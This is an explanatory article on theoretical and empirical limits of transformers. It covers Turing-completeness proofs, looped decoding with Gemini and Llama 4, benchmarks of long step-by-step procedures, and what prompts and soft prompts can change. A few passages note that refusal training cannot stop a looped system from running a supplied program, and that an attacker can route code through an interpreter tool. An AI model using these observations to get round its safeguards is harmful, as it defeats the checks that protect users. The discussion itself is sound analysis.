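Researchers have proved this limit for some problems. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Michael Hahn that finite transformers without a chain of thought can't compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. Li and Wang write in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. If the number of reasoning tokens grows as a fixed power of the input's length, the same model can solve any problem an ordinary computer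 can solve in polynomial time.

A transformer limited to O(log n) reasoning steps on an input of length n can solve only problems that a computer could solve with very little working memory. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, those problems don't include determining whether you can get from one place to another in a network of one-way streets. Qiu and colleagues therefore think that long chains of thought are very likely unavoidable for hard problems, and that better constructions would shorten them only slightly.

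The transformer writes each intermediate result as a token and reads it back as input. For instance, a program that computes parity can move along tape A and flip a cell on tape B whenever it reads a 1. The transformer writes each flip as a token, which its layers can use when they process the next token. With enough tokens, a network of fixed depth can therefore carry out a computation of any length.

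### What the existence of Γ shows about other models

The theorem establishes only that "there exists a transformer" that can run any program written in its prompt. A transformer whose weights are all zero gives the same output whatever the prompt, so it cannot run programs, even if it has the same general design as Γ and differs only in its weights. A product's weights come from training on text and on human or automated feedback, and the theorem does not show whether such training produces anything like Γ. Qiu and colleagues make this point and leave open for future research whether a transformer can learn to simulate their machine.

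An attacker would also gain little from Γ. Every program has a suitable prompt, and anyone who can write the program can translate it mechanically into that prompt. But Γ has no tools and contains no facts about subjects such as chemistry or computer networks. To get a dangerous answer from it, an attacker would have to put everything needed to compute that answer into the prompt, and they could run the same program much faster on a laptop. A trained model is worth attacking because of what its weights and tools add to the prompt, and a theorem about universal computation doesn't measure that.

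The proof makes several other assumptions that products don't meet. It assumes exact arithmetic, although the precision bound shows how much accuracy would be enough. It also assumes that the context window is unlimited and that Γ always picks the most probable token. Finally, Γ's attention uses hardmax, whereas commercial models use softmax, which gives every token some weight and higher-scoring tokens more.

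### Softmax attention

Replacing hardmax with softmax is difficult because Γ depends on attention selecting exactly one write step from a long record. When the two best scores differ by half a trillionth, softmax gives both tokens practically the same weight and returns a blend of two cells.

*Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that softmax transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete. The proof simulates a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few whole-number counters. The machine can add fixed amounts to the counters and test whether they are zero, which is enough for any computation. A counter's value depends only on how often the machine has raised and lowered it, so a transformer that can count tokens in its record can recover the value. This avoids the problem of locating a particular token.

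Counting alone ignores order, so without information about position, the transformers in the proof can handle inputs made of one repeated letter but can't recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues therefore added relative positional encodings, which adjust the attention between two tokens according to their relative positions. With these, the result holds for arbitrary inputs. The proof also multiplies attention scores by log n to keep attention sharp on long texts, so the network differs slightly from a standard transformer.

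Their theorem provides one transformer for each problem. But one of those problems is to find out whether a given program accepts a given input, so a single softmax transformer can do this for all programs. This approach is less efficient than Γ. A counter machine changes its counters only by fixed amounts, so storing the contents of a 100-cell tape in a counter can take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

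Jiang and colleagues also partly address the question of learning. They prove that an idealised training procedure, which favours small and simple transformers and has correct chains of thought to imitate, eventually finds a transformer that works on inputs of every length, even though it trains only on inputs up to some length. In their experiments, trained transformers learned tasks such as recognising prime numbers and then handled inputs longer than those they had trained on. This makes it more plausible that training can produce general procedures. But training on correct records of one task is very different from training on internet text, and the guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary training methods.

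### A transformer whose size stays constant

Li and Wang removed the need for growing precision by basing their construction on the Post machine, which keeps its data in a queue and is as powerful as a Turing machine. At each step, it removes the item at the front of the queue and may add something at the back. A transformer with a sliding window behaves much like this, because each new token pushes the oldest one out of the window.

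In one construction, every token carries one tape symbol and the simulated machine's current state. A single layer with a single attention unit reads the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. A small network then applies the machine's rule and writes the next token. The whole tape passes through the window repeatedly. If the machine is universal, the same transformer can run any program written in its prompt.

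With this design, the window only has to be as long as the memory the computation uses, whereas Γ has to keep a record of every step. Li and Wang prove that, if s(n) is at least n, constant-size transformers with a window of O(s(n)) tokens can solve exactly the same yes-or-no problems as Turing machines with O(s(n)) cells of tape.

The drawback is a longer run. A computation with t steps and s cells can take O(t · s) tokens, because the machine may have to cycle through the whole queue to make one move. Again ignoring constants, a million steps on a thousand cells would need a window of only about a thousand tokens, but the model might have to write a billion tokens in total.

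The proof still relies on hardmax attention. Lengthening the context window also requires changing the positional encoding, using a formula that Li and Wang give. All the other weights can stay the same, and the number and precision of the weights don't change.

### A product with a fixed window

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that none of this makes a deployed model Turing-complete. A deployed model has a context window of fixed length and numbers of fixed precision. A proof that lengthens the window or adds precision as the task grows describes a family of models, one for each task size. They count all three papers above among those that claim Turing-completeness. They think results about such families help determine what resources a task requires, but that people misread them as results about a single system.

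People call laptops universal computers even though no laptop has unlimited memory, and one could call a fixed transformer universal on the same grounds. The comparison holds up somewhat, particularly for Li and Wang's transformer, where a larger memory changes only the positional encoding. It fits Γ less well, because Γ also needs more precise arithmetic as the computation grows, while a laptop doesn't need a more precise processor when its owner adds a disk.

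When the text outgrows the model's window, ordinary software decides what the model sees next, and Cui and colleagues show that what the whole system can compute depends heavily on this software. This analysis is the most useful part of their paper for judging real products. Some coding assistants replace older text with a summary. If that is all the software does, the system has only a constant amount of working memory, however long it runs, which isn't enough to check whether brackets nested to any depth match. Another method moves the window forward one token at a time and adds each new token to the end of the stored text. This keeps as much text as the original input contained, so the memory grows in proportion to the input.

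Other systems can call tools. If one of those tools can run Python programs, the Python interpreter makes the system Turing-complete, whatever the transformer itself can do. An attacker then only needs to get the model to pass a program to the interpreter.

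## Do real language models have this property?

Qiu and colleagues' theorem is about a hand-built transformer, so it doesn't show whether trained models can run arbitrary programs. The computer scientist Dale Schuurmans and his colleagues have tested this in a series of papers since 2023. They found that several existing models can, as can small networks with random weights. In every case, though, the system that runs the programs consists of a model and a loop of ordinary software around it.

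### A model with an external memory

A language model on its own can't be universal, because a deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. This makes it equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory (Schuurmans, 2023, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*).

Schuurmans got around this by connecting Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory of named entries. In each cycle, software takes the prompt stored under the name "op", fills in any values it refers to, and sends it to the model. The software then scans the reply for assignments of new values to entries and carries them out. An assignment can change "op", which determines the next prompt. Schuurmans restricted the software to pattern matching and simple updates so that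 it couldn't do the interesting part of the computation.

He used this system to simulate U₁₅,₂, a very small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. Each state has its own prompt, which tells the model what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, depending on the symbol under the head. There are only 29 different cases, because in one state the symbol makes no difference. Schuurmans tested them all at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, and the model answered every one correctly.

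Schuurmans reports that the model's behaviour was brittle and that he didn't succeed with every model he tried. He couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if, then, else", so he rewrote them all as "if, then".

### Lag systems

In 2023 the software still had to look up and update entries in memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) replaced the memory with a single string of symbols, which is closer to how a language model produces text. This approach is based on the Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963.

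A Lag system consists of a string and a list of rules. In the version used here, the system reads the first two symbols of the string at each step, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

For a toy example, take a string of letters in which one letter is a capital. The capital marks the position of a Turing machine's head. There are three kinds of rule:

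- If both letters are small, add a copy of the first.
- If the first is small and the second is a capital, add the first as a capital.
- If the first is a capital and the second is small, add the first as a small letter.

Starting from `a b C d`, the system runs as follows.

| Step | First two symbols | Added to the end | New string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a b` | `a` | `b C d a` |
| 2 | `b C` | `B` | `C d a B` |
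| 3 | `C d` | `c` | `d a B c` |

If you think of the string as a ring and start reading at `a`, it has changed from `a b C d` to `a B c d`. The head has moved one place to the left.

Moving it to the right takes far more steps. When a symbol goes to the end of the string, its new form depends only on its old form and its right-hand neighbour, so information can only travel left. To get one place to the right, a signal has to travel left around the whole ring, while other markers keep track of where it started. In the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, a move to the left takes 2n steps for a string of n symbols, and an ordinary move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and an ordinary move to the right takes 980,400.

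In the toy system, every rule adds one symbol and every step deletes one, so the string never grows. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a system with only rules like these can't be universal, because its memory is limited to the length of its input. A universal system also needs some rules that add two symbols. In their construction, those rules add a blank cell when the head reaches the end of the tape.

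Translating U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system gave 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules add two symbols.

### The proof by simulation

To run this system on a language model, Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a system prompt containing copies of the full list of rules. In each call, the software sends the model this prompt, followed by the first two symbols of the string. It then adds the model's reply to the end of the string and moves forward one symbol. This resembles ordinary autoregressive decoding, except that the string can be far longer than the context window, and the reply goes at the end of the string instead of directly after the text the model has just read.

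Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly with one such system prompt. Google later retired the model, so outsiders could no longer check the result. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) therefore repeated the work in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. They used a smaller Lag system with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search found the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback.

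The proof has a part that requires testing and a part that requires only logic. Let M be the model with deterministic decoding, S the system prompt, E a code that writes each Lag symbol as a pair of tokens, and h a symbol that ends the reply. The researchers tested that, for every rule s₁s₂ → t,

M(S E(s₁) E(s₂)) = E(t) E(h).

For the 14 rules that add two symbols, t stands for both of them.

The rest of the proof is by induction. Suppose that after k steps, the software's string exactly encodes the Lag system's string. In the next call, the model gets the first two symbols. This pair is one of the 1,857 that the researchers tested, so the reply is correct and the encoding is still exact after k + 1 steps. Since the encoding was exact at the start, it stays exact throughout the run.

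A finite number of tests can therefore cover infinitely many runs of any length. Every run uses the same system prompt. To run a different program, the user changes only the starting string, which holds the program and its data.

### Universality without training

The 2024 paper ended with the "admittedly extreme" conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer before any training. On this view, learning to predict human text only makes the model's inputs and outputs understandable to people.

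Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small frozen networks with random weights: an attention network, a recurrent network, and a "meta network" that adjusts a small internal network as it processes input. Because an untrained network can't follow written rules, the researchers used two helper networks instead of a system prompt. An encoder turned each of the 249 symbols into a vector, and a decoder turned vectors back into symbols. They trained only these helpers, until the frozen network applied all 1,857 rules.

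With vectors of 64 numbers, this worked for all 30 random sets of weights in each design. Training could run for up to 20,000 rounds, but the quickest runs needed only about 1,000. Each success proves that one particular network is universal, and together they are good evidence that such networks commonly are, although the ones tested were tiny compared with Llama 4.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training increases a model's programmability, meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want, but isn't the source of its computational power. People can direct a trained model in ordinary language, while an untrained one responds usefully only to a code that someone has fitted to it.

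One could object that the result is mostly due to the trained encoder, and this is partly right. There was no system prompt, so the 1,857 rules must have entered through the code, which consists of 249 vectors of 64 numbers, or almost 16,000 values. The code is also closer to a soft prompt than to anything an ordinary user could type.

But the encoder and decoder each handle one symbol at a time. A rule's output depends on two symbols together, so the frozen network has to combine them. Random networks apparently combine their inputs in enough different ways that training can find a code that fits the rules. Similarly, Englert and Lazić found a suitable program for their random image networks once they used a better search method.

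### How much of the computer is the model?

Schuurmans's point about finite automata still applies to all these models. The unlimited memory is in the string, which the software stores. Each call gives the model only two symbols from the string, and Llama 4 just had to find that pair in a list of rules in its prompt and copy out the answer.

This task demands very little of a model. Schuurmans and colleagues themselves prove that a 4-gram model can be universal under the same procedure. Such a model is little more than a table that predicts each token from the three before it, and people used such tables long before modern language models. A short conventional program with a 1,857-line table would also work.

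But the loop isn't universal by itself, since without the rules it can only store and move symbols. It therefore seems fair to call the model and loop together a universal computer, as we would a laptop with its memory. It seems less fair to call universality "intrinsic" to language model decoding, as the 2026 title does, because ordinary products don't pass old text through the model two symbols at a time.

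Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that a language model's failure at a reasoning task can't come from an inherent computational limit, so one can in principle blame the prompt. This is correct for the looped system, where each computable answer has some starting string that would produce it. But someone who asks a chatbot to settle the flatmates' shared costs sends one prompt and gets one reply. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and the model may well fail for reasons that no rewording would fix.

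### What random errors would do

The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. Most products add some randomness when they pick tokens, so the model will occasionally misapply even a rule it nearly always gets right.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for the effect of such errors. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the run. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ, and the length of run that succeeds with probability s is

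H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If a model picks the wrong symbol once in a million calls, half of all runs will have failed after about 693,000 calls. But moving the head one place to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls, so this system would probably fail before completing one such move.

The software could reduce random errors by making each call three times and taking the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would lower the error rate from one in a million to about three in a trillion. So random errors don't rule out long computations, but correcting them takes even more software outside the model. Repetition also doesn't help when the model consistently gets a rule wrong.

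### How many steps models get right

We can learn very little from the universality results about how well a model follows a long procedure in normal use. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* using tag systems, which are close relatives of Lag systems. At each step, their systems read the first symbol of a string, add the output of that symbol's rule to the end and delete the first two symbols. Each model had to write out up to 30 steps for each of 100 random systems.

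| Model | Runs completed without an error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% |

Lewandowski and colleagues proved Llama 4 Maverick universal, and the 2024 proof was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though possibly a different version from the one tested here. The results don't conflict. In the proofs, the software made a fresh call to the model for every step, with a prompt that the researchers had adjusted until no rule failed. In this test, the model had to carry out the whole run by itself.

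Wu and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Pro continue for up to 1,000 steps on ten systems. Its first error came as early as step 16 and as late as step 683. In their tests, performance was stable at temperatures from 0 to 1, which add at most moderate randomness, and got worse only above that.

Sinha and colleagues used an easier procedure. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, followed by a list of words, and asked for the total of their numbers. They measured the longest list each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. This was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Without a chain of thought, even very large models handled at most about six words, which fits the theoretical limits on transformers that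 answer immediately.

However, computing a sum is easier than simulating a Turing machine, because a model can add the numbers in separate groups and combine the results, whereas each step of a Turing machine depends on the one before. The assumption of a constant error rate can also be too optimistic. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers earlier in a conversation, models that answered without thinking first made more mistakes later. The thinking models they tested didn't have this problem.

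Results are worse when later steps depend on earlier ones. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures in which each step combines earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step procedures. When steps could refer to results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent one, accuracy dropped by about 24 percentage points.

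The averages include some very small models, but gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, also lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures. Part of this drop may come from difficulty with arithmetic, since repeated multiplication can produce enormous numbers. But models also often stopped before the last step or gave no answer.

In the most direct and most recent test, *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to run 116 random Turing machines, one step per request. Accuracy dropped sharply after 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs that should have lasted at least 60 steps were still error-free at step 60. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any of the 128-step runs.

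Both managed this only when each request included the entire conversation so far. They did worse when given just the rules and the current tape, which is closer to the set-up in the universality proofs. Lima and colleagues suspect that seeing its earlier worked steps helps a model get the next one right. The task was also harder than applying a Lag rule, because the model had to reproduce the whole tape at every step, not just one or two symbols. Gemini's 116 runs with full history cost about $199, though a laptop could finish the same computations almost instantly.

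These figures are probably low for the best current models. Lima and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, and developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests. Progress can also be fast. Gemini Pro jumped from 10% to 94% between two generations. Still, all four studies found that accuracy falls as procedures get longer, even when the prompt spells out every step. A model with a Python interpreter can avoid much of this problem.

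### Why universality doesn't measure danger

An untrained, random network with 64-number vectors can't write a phishing email or explain how to make a poison, yet it is universal in the same sense as Llama 4. A suitable 4-gram table is Turing-complete too. Turing-completeness therefore can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, and it doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous.

In the Llama 4 proof, the model's input is always one of the same 1,857 pairs of symbols, whatever program the string contains. The model therefore can't distinguish a chess program from malware, and it will run both. Strictly speaking, this proves that refusal training can't prevent the looped system from carrying out a forbidden computation. But, as with Γ, this is almost useless to an attacker, who would have to supply the whole program.

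Security depends more on how easily an attacker can find a prompt that works, which can differ greatly even among universal models. A model that scores poorly on long procedures may still be vulnerable, because forwarding a confidential email to a stranger takes only a couple of steps.

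## What can a prompt change while the weights stay the same?

In the universality proofs for Gemini and Llama 4, outside software queried the model about one pair of symbols at a time. With an ordinary prompt, the network processes the instruction together with the material it applies to. Much of what a prompt can do depends on how the network combines the two.

Research on this question usually divides the prompt into a fixed prefix, such as an operator's instruction, and a query that follows it and changes from case to case, such as a user's question.

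### How a prefix enters the computation

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the row, and each layer updates these vectors. For position i in the query, the weighted average that attention produces is

tᵢ = Σ(prefix) aᵢⱼvⱼ + Σ(query) aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is the information from position j. The weights aᵢⱼ come from scores sᵢⱼ, which depend on the vectors at both positions, through the softmax formula

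aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ).

The sum in the denominator covers both the prefix and the query, so their attention weights add up to 1. Any weight on the prefix reduces the weight left for the query.

Suppose a hotel guest types "Breakfast when" and, at the last position, exp(s) is 3 for "Breakfast" and 2 for "when". Without a prefix, their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the operator adds the one-token prefix "Spanish", whose exp(s) is 5, the attention weights become 0.5 for "Spanish", 0.3 for "Breakfast" and 0.2 for "when", so half of the result comes from the prefix.

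A small network then processes the result at each position separately. Its nonlinear units are much like the ReLUs in the image classifiers, and the prefix's contribution can switch some of them on or off. The next attention layer starts from the changed vectors, so its scores change too, and the changes continue through the later layers. A single word can therefore affect the whole answer without changing any weights.

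### A prefix as a temporary weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prefix has the same effect on such a layer as a particular small change to the weights. Let A(x) be the attention result for a token x without the prefix, A(C, x) the result with prefix C, and W the first weight matrix of the small network. The network normally computes W·A(C, x). It would get the same numbers without the prefix if someone replaced W with W + ΔW, where

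ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) confirms this. A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², so the two cancel and leave W(A(C, x) − A(x)), which is exactly what the prefix added.

For example, suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the prefix changes the attention result from (1, 0) to (1, 1). With the prefix, the network computes W·(1, 1) = (3, 3). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), so W + ΔW has the rows (3, 1) and (3, 3). Multiplying this by the original attention result (1, 0) also gives (3, 3).

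ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it can change all 16.8 million entries, but 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it completely.

Dherin and colleagues also tested the formula numerically in a ten-layer transformer, where the layers' outputs with a prefix and with changed weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) independently extended the rank-one result, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama.

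Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request and calculated changed weights for each new token to replace its effect. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same token at every step as the original model given the request. With 16-bit arithmetic, the tokens matched 87.5% of the time, and a numerically more stable version of the formula for the weights raised this to 100%.

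The theorem shows that a change in a layer's input can be rewritten as a change in its weights, ΔW, though the hardware never computes ΔW. This works even for networks with random weights and for nonsense prefixes, so it doesn't show that a model fine-tunes itself whenever it reads a prompt. For separate evidence that the changes resemble learning, Dherin and colleagues compared putting examples in a prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. However, they tested a transformer trained on linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model.

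ΔW also depends on the token x. In the example above, a token with the attention result (0, 1) would generally need a different ΔW. Fine-tuning produces one new W for all tokens, so prompting is exactly equivalent to changing the weights only for one token at a time.

### Function vectors

In a full transformer, each layer also adds its input directly to its output, so the exact formula needs a second correction, a vector that shifts the result. Dherin and colleagues note that this vector resembles the function vectors, also called task vectors, that other researchers found in language models in 2023.

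Researchers get a function vector by running a model on prompts with several worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recording the internal vectors that result. They then insert a vector obtained this way while the model processes a new word with no examples. If the model gives the opposite, the vector must carry the information about which task to perform. Hendel et al. and Todd et al. both found that this works for a range of simple tasks.

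This experiment is better evidence about trained language models than the equation for ΔW, because the researchers changed one internal vector and saw the behaviour change. It suggests that worked examples mostly identify a task, which the weights then carry out. But the tasks were short, and a page of detailed instructions may not fit into one vector.

### The limit on relative attention

In the hotel example, the prefix reduced the weights of "Breakfast" and "when" from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2, but the ratio stayed at 3 to 2. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that this always happens. If a prefix token takes a share α of the weight at some position and supplies the information p, every query token keeps 1 − α of its old weight, and the result changes from t to

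(1 − α)t + αp.

The prefix can therefore dilute the query and push the result in the direction of p, but it can't make "when" matter more than "Breakfast". Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the scores. A longer prefix can push in more directions, but in the learned prefixes Petrov and colleagues examined, the split of attention among the prefix positions hardly varied with the query.

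A small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order illustrates the limit. When it wrote its first output, its single attention head attended mostly to the smallest numbers. Full fine-tuning taught the model to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning, which adds freely chosen vectors at every layer, did not. After prefix-tuning, the head still attended mostly to the smallest numbers, the zeros, and the model wrote an unsorted list.

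Prefix-tuning is more powerful than typed prompting, since every typed prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent set of vectors at all layers. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can draw out skills the model learned in training and combine them for similar tasks, but may fail on tasks that need new attention patterns. The small number of adjustable values only partly explains this limit, because fine-tuning the same number of weights could be enough to learn the new task.

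The proof covers only a layer that receives the same query vectors with and without the prefix, as the first layer does. In later layers, the prefix has already altered the query vectors, so it can indirectly change their relative attention. A model with dozens of layers gives the prefix far more opportunity to do this than the sorting model does. For large language models, the result is probably better read as a reason why prompts bring out existing skills more easily than they add new ones, rather than as a list of tasks that prompts can't make a model do.

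### Selecting a task from training

For coin flips, we can calculate exactly what a prefix should achieve. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias varied at random from one sequence to the next. After *a* heads and *b* tails, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2), and trained networks' predictions come close to it.

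The researchers then wanted the network to predict a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A hard prompt here is a list of flips that serves as evidence about the coin. With one head and five tails, the estimate is 2/8, or 25%, and it would keep shifting as new flips arrived. A longer list with 20 heads and 80 tails brings the estimate closer, to 21/102, or about 20.6%. None of the 64 hard prompts of six flips gave optimal predictions, but a soft prompt of six vectors did.

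The next target was a mixture of two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction is almost exactly 80%, because the coin is almost certainly the second one. A network that starts with every bias equally likely would predict 11/12, or about 92%. Adding flips to the prefix doesn't help, because they narrow the estimate to a single value, and this task requires keeping both 20% and 80% as possibilities.

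No hard or soft prefix solved this task, and lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors made no important difference. Fine-tuning all the weights solved it. The network had seen coins like both of these in training, so prefixes can fail on a task that combines familiar components.

Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model, because nobody can describe its training data exactly. A language model might handle the two coins after reading one English sentence about them, because its training text describes many similar situations.

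### Soft prompts that can produce any function

Other researchers have proved that soft prompts can make a fixed network approximate practically any function. Most of these proofs don't contradict Petrov and colleagues' result, because they let the researchers choose the network. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a strong enough transformer can approximate any function in a broad class of functions on sequences, given a suitable soft prompt for each function. It also describes a dataset that, under certain assumptions, a single-layer transformer with already fixed weights can't learn with any soft prompt.

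Later proofs have weaker requirements. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that one attention head is enough if the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses eight layers, at most eight heads and a short prompt, but requires a special activation function in the first layer.

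Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need to choose the weights. Their transformer has a single attention layer with random weights, and its query is one token that represents a point x. Each of the n vectors in the soft prompt stores a known point xᵢ and the function's value yᵢ there. The researchers solve linear equations to encode these pairs so that the frozen network computes approximately

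f(x) ≈ Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²).

This is a weighted average of the known values in which nearby points count most, and h determines how near they have to be. Attention suits this because it computes weighted averages of the same form. With random weights, the equations have a solution with probability 1.

A small error bound can require a very long prompt. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α + d)), where α measures how smooth the function is and d is the number of dimensions in which x can vary. With α = 1, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 32 times as many vectors in one dimension and a million times as many in ten. The vectors may also have to contain larger numbers as the prompt grows, although a wider network partly offsets this increase.

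This is all consistent with the limit on relative attention, because Hsu and Lai's query is a single token and has no relative attention within it to change. The result depends entirely on how much attention that token gives to each stored point, which the soft prompt completely controls. In effect, the network looks up answers in a table supplied by the prompt. Petrov and colleagues describe their positive result in similar terms. They constructed a transformer in which one soft vector can specify the reply to every possible one-token query, but the vector needs as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens.

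Liu, Andoni and Hsu went further in *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) and proved that one fixed transformer can exactly simulate every other transformer of a given size, including on long queries. Random weights also work, with probability 1. But the user has to change the embedding matrix, which converts all input into vectors, rather than just add a prefix. Changing this matrix is closer to using the trained encoder that Lewandowski and colleagues combined with their random networks.

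The fixed network also has to be wide. Suppose it simulates a transformer that has four layers and uses vectors of 64 numbers. By Liu and colleagues' formula, vectors of 640 numbers are enough if each layer has one attention head. The formula gives 4,864 for two heads and 861,184 for eight. They also prove that any simulation that copies the original's attention patterns must have this kind of growth. Their transformers consist only of attention layers, without the small networks in between.

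Petrov and colleagues used LLaMA-7B to estimate roughly how much more a soft vector can do than a typed token. When they tried each of the model's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively.

### Counting prompts

Vocabulary size also limits how much information a typed prompt can carry, regardless of how the network works. With 131,072 (2¹⁷) possible tokens at each position, one token carries at most 17 bits.

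| | Most information it can hold |
|---|---|
| One token from 131,072 | 17 bits |
| One soft vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers | 65,536 bits |
| A prompt of a million tokens | 17 million bits |
| 100 billion 16-bit weights | 1.6 trillion bits |

The weights can hold about 94,000 times as much information as the million-token prompt. This compares maximum capacities, which neither weights nor prompts fully use, but the gap is so large that a prompt can't replace most of what a model has learned.

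The same reasoning shows how many arbitrary answers a prefix can fix. Suppose someone wants a model to give particular yes-or-no answers to N questions, with no pattern to them. There are 2ᴺ possible sets of answers. A prefix of L tokens has 2¹⁷ᴸ possible versions, and with deterministic decoding, each version produces only one set of answers. To have a prefix for every set, one needs

2¹⁷ᴸ ≥ 2ᴺ, and therefore L ≥ N/17.

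Allowing shorter prefixes too doesn't change this bound. For a million questions, the prefix needs at least 58,824 tokens, whatever its wording. A model may well need more, because it would have to decode such a compressed list.

A much shorter prefix can be enough when the answers follow a pattern. "Say yes if the number is prime" fixes the answers to infinitely many questions in a few tokens, provided the model can test whether a number is prime. The counting argument shows that some sets of answers have no short prefix, but not which ones. An attacker who wants a recruitment model to approve one CV has to specify very little information, so this limit doesn't prevent that attack.

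### How many outputs a transformer can produce

The number of possible hard prompts also limits the outputs. There are too few m-token prompts to produce every possible text longer than m tokens. Soft prompts contain far more information, but they have a similar limit if the network works with finite precision. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*

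Suppose a soft prompt has m vectors of d numbers, each number lies between −r and r, and the network can't distinguish values less than ε apart. Then it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts. If it always picks the most probable token, each of them leads to one output. There are Vⁿ texts of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, so some must be inaccessible, meaning that no prompt of this length produces them, once

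n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

The limit on n grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Beyond it, the share of texts the model can produce shrinks exponentially. For example, if each vector has 1,536 numbers with 256 distinguishable values each, and the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, the formula allows about 723 output tokens per vector. Adding randomness when the software picks tokens doesn't help much, because it can't give an inaccessible text a probability above 50%.

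Meyer and colleagues tested this on small models from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They froze each model, chose a text and adjusted the soft vectors until the model reproduced the text exactly or the search failed. They report detailed results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and prompts of one to five vectors. Success was common up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. This length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. It was greater for book passages than for random strings, probably because the model can already predict much of a book's wording.

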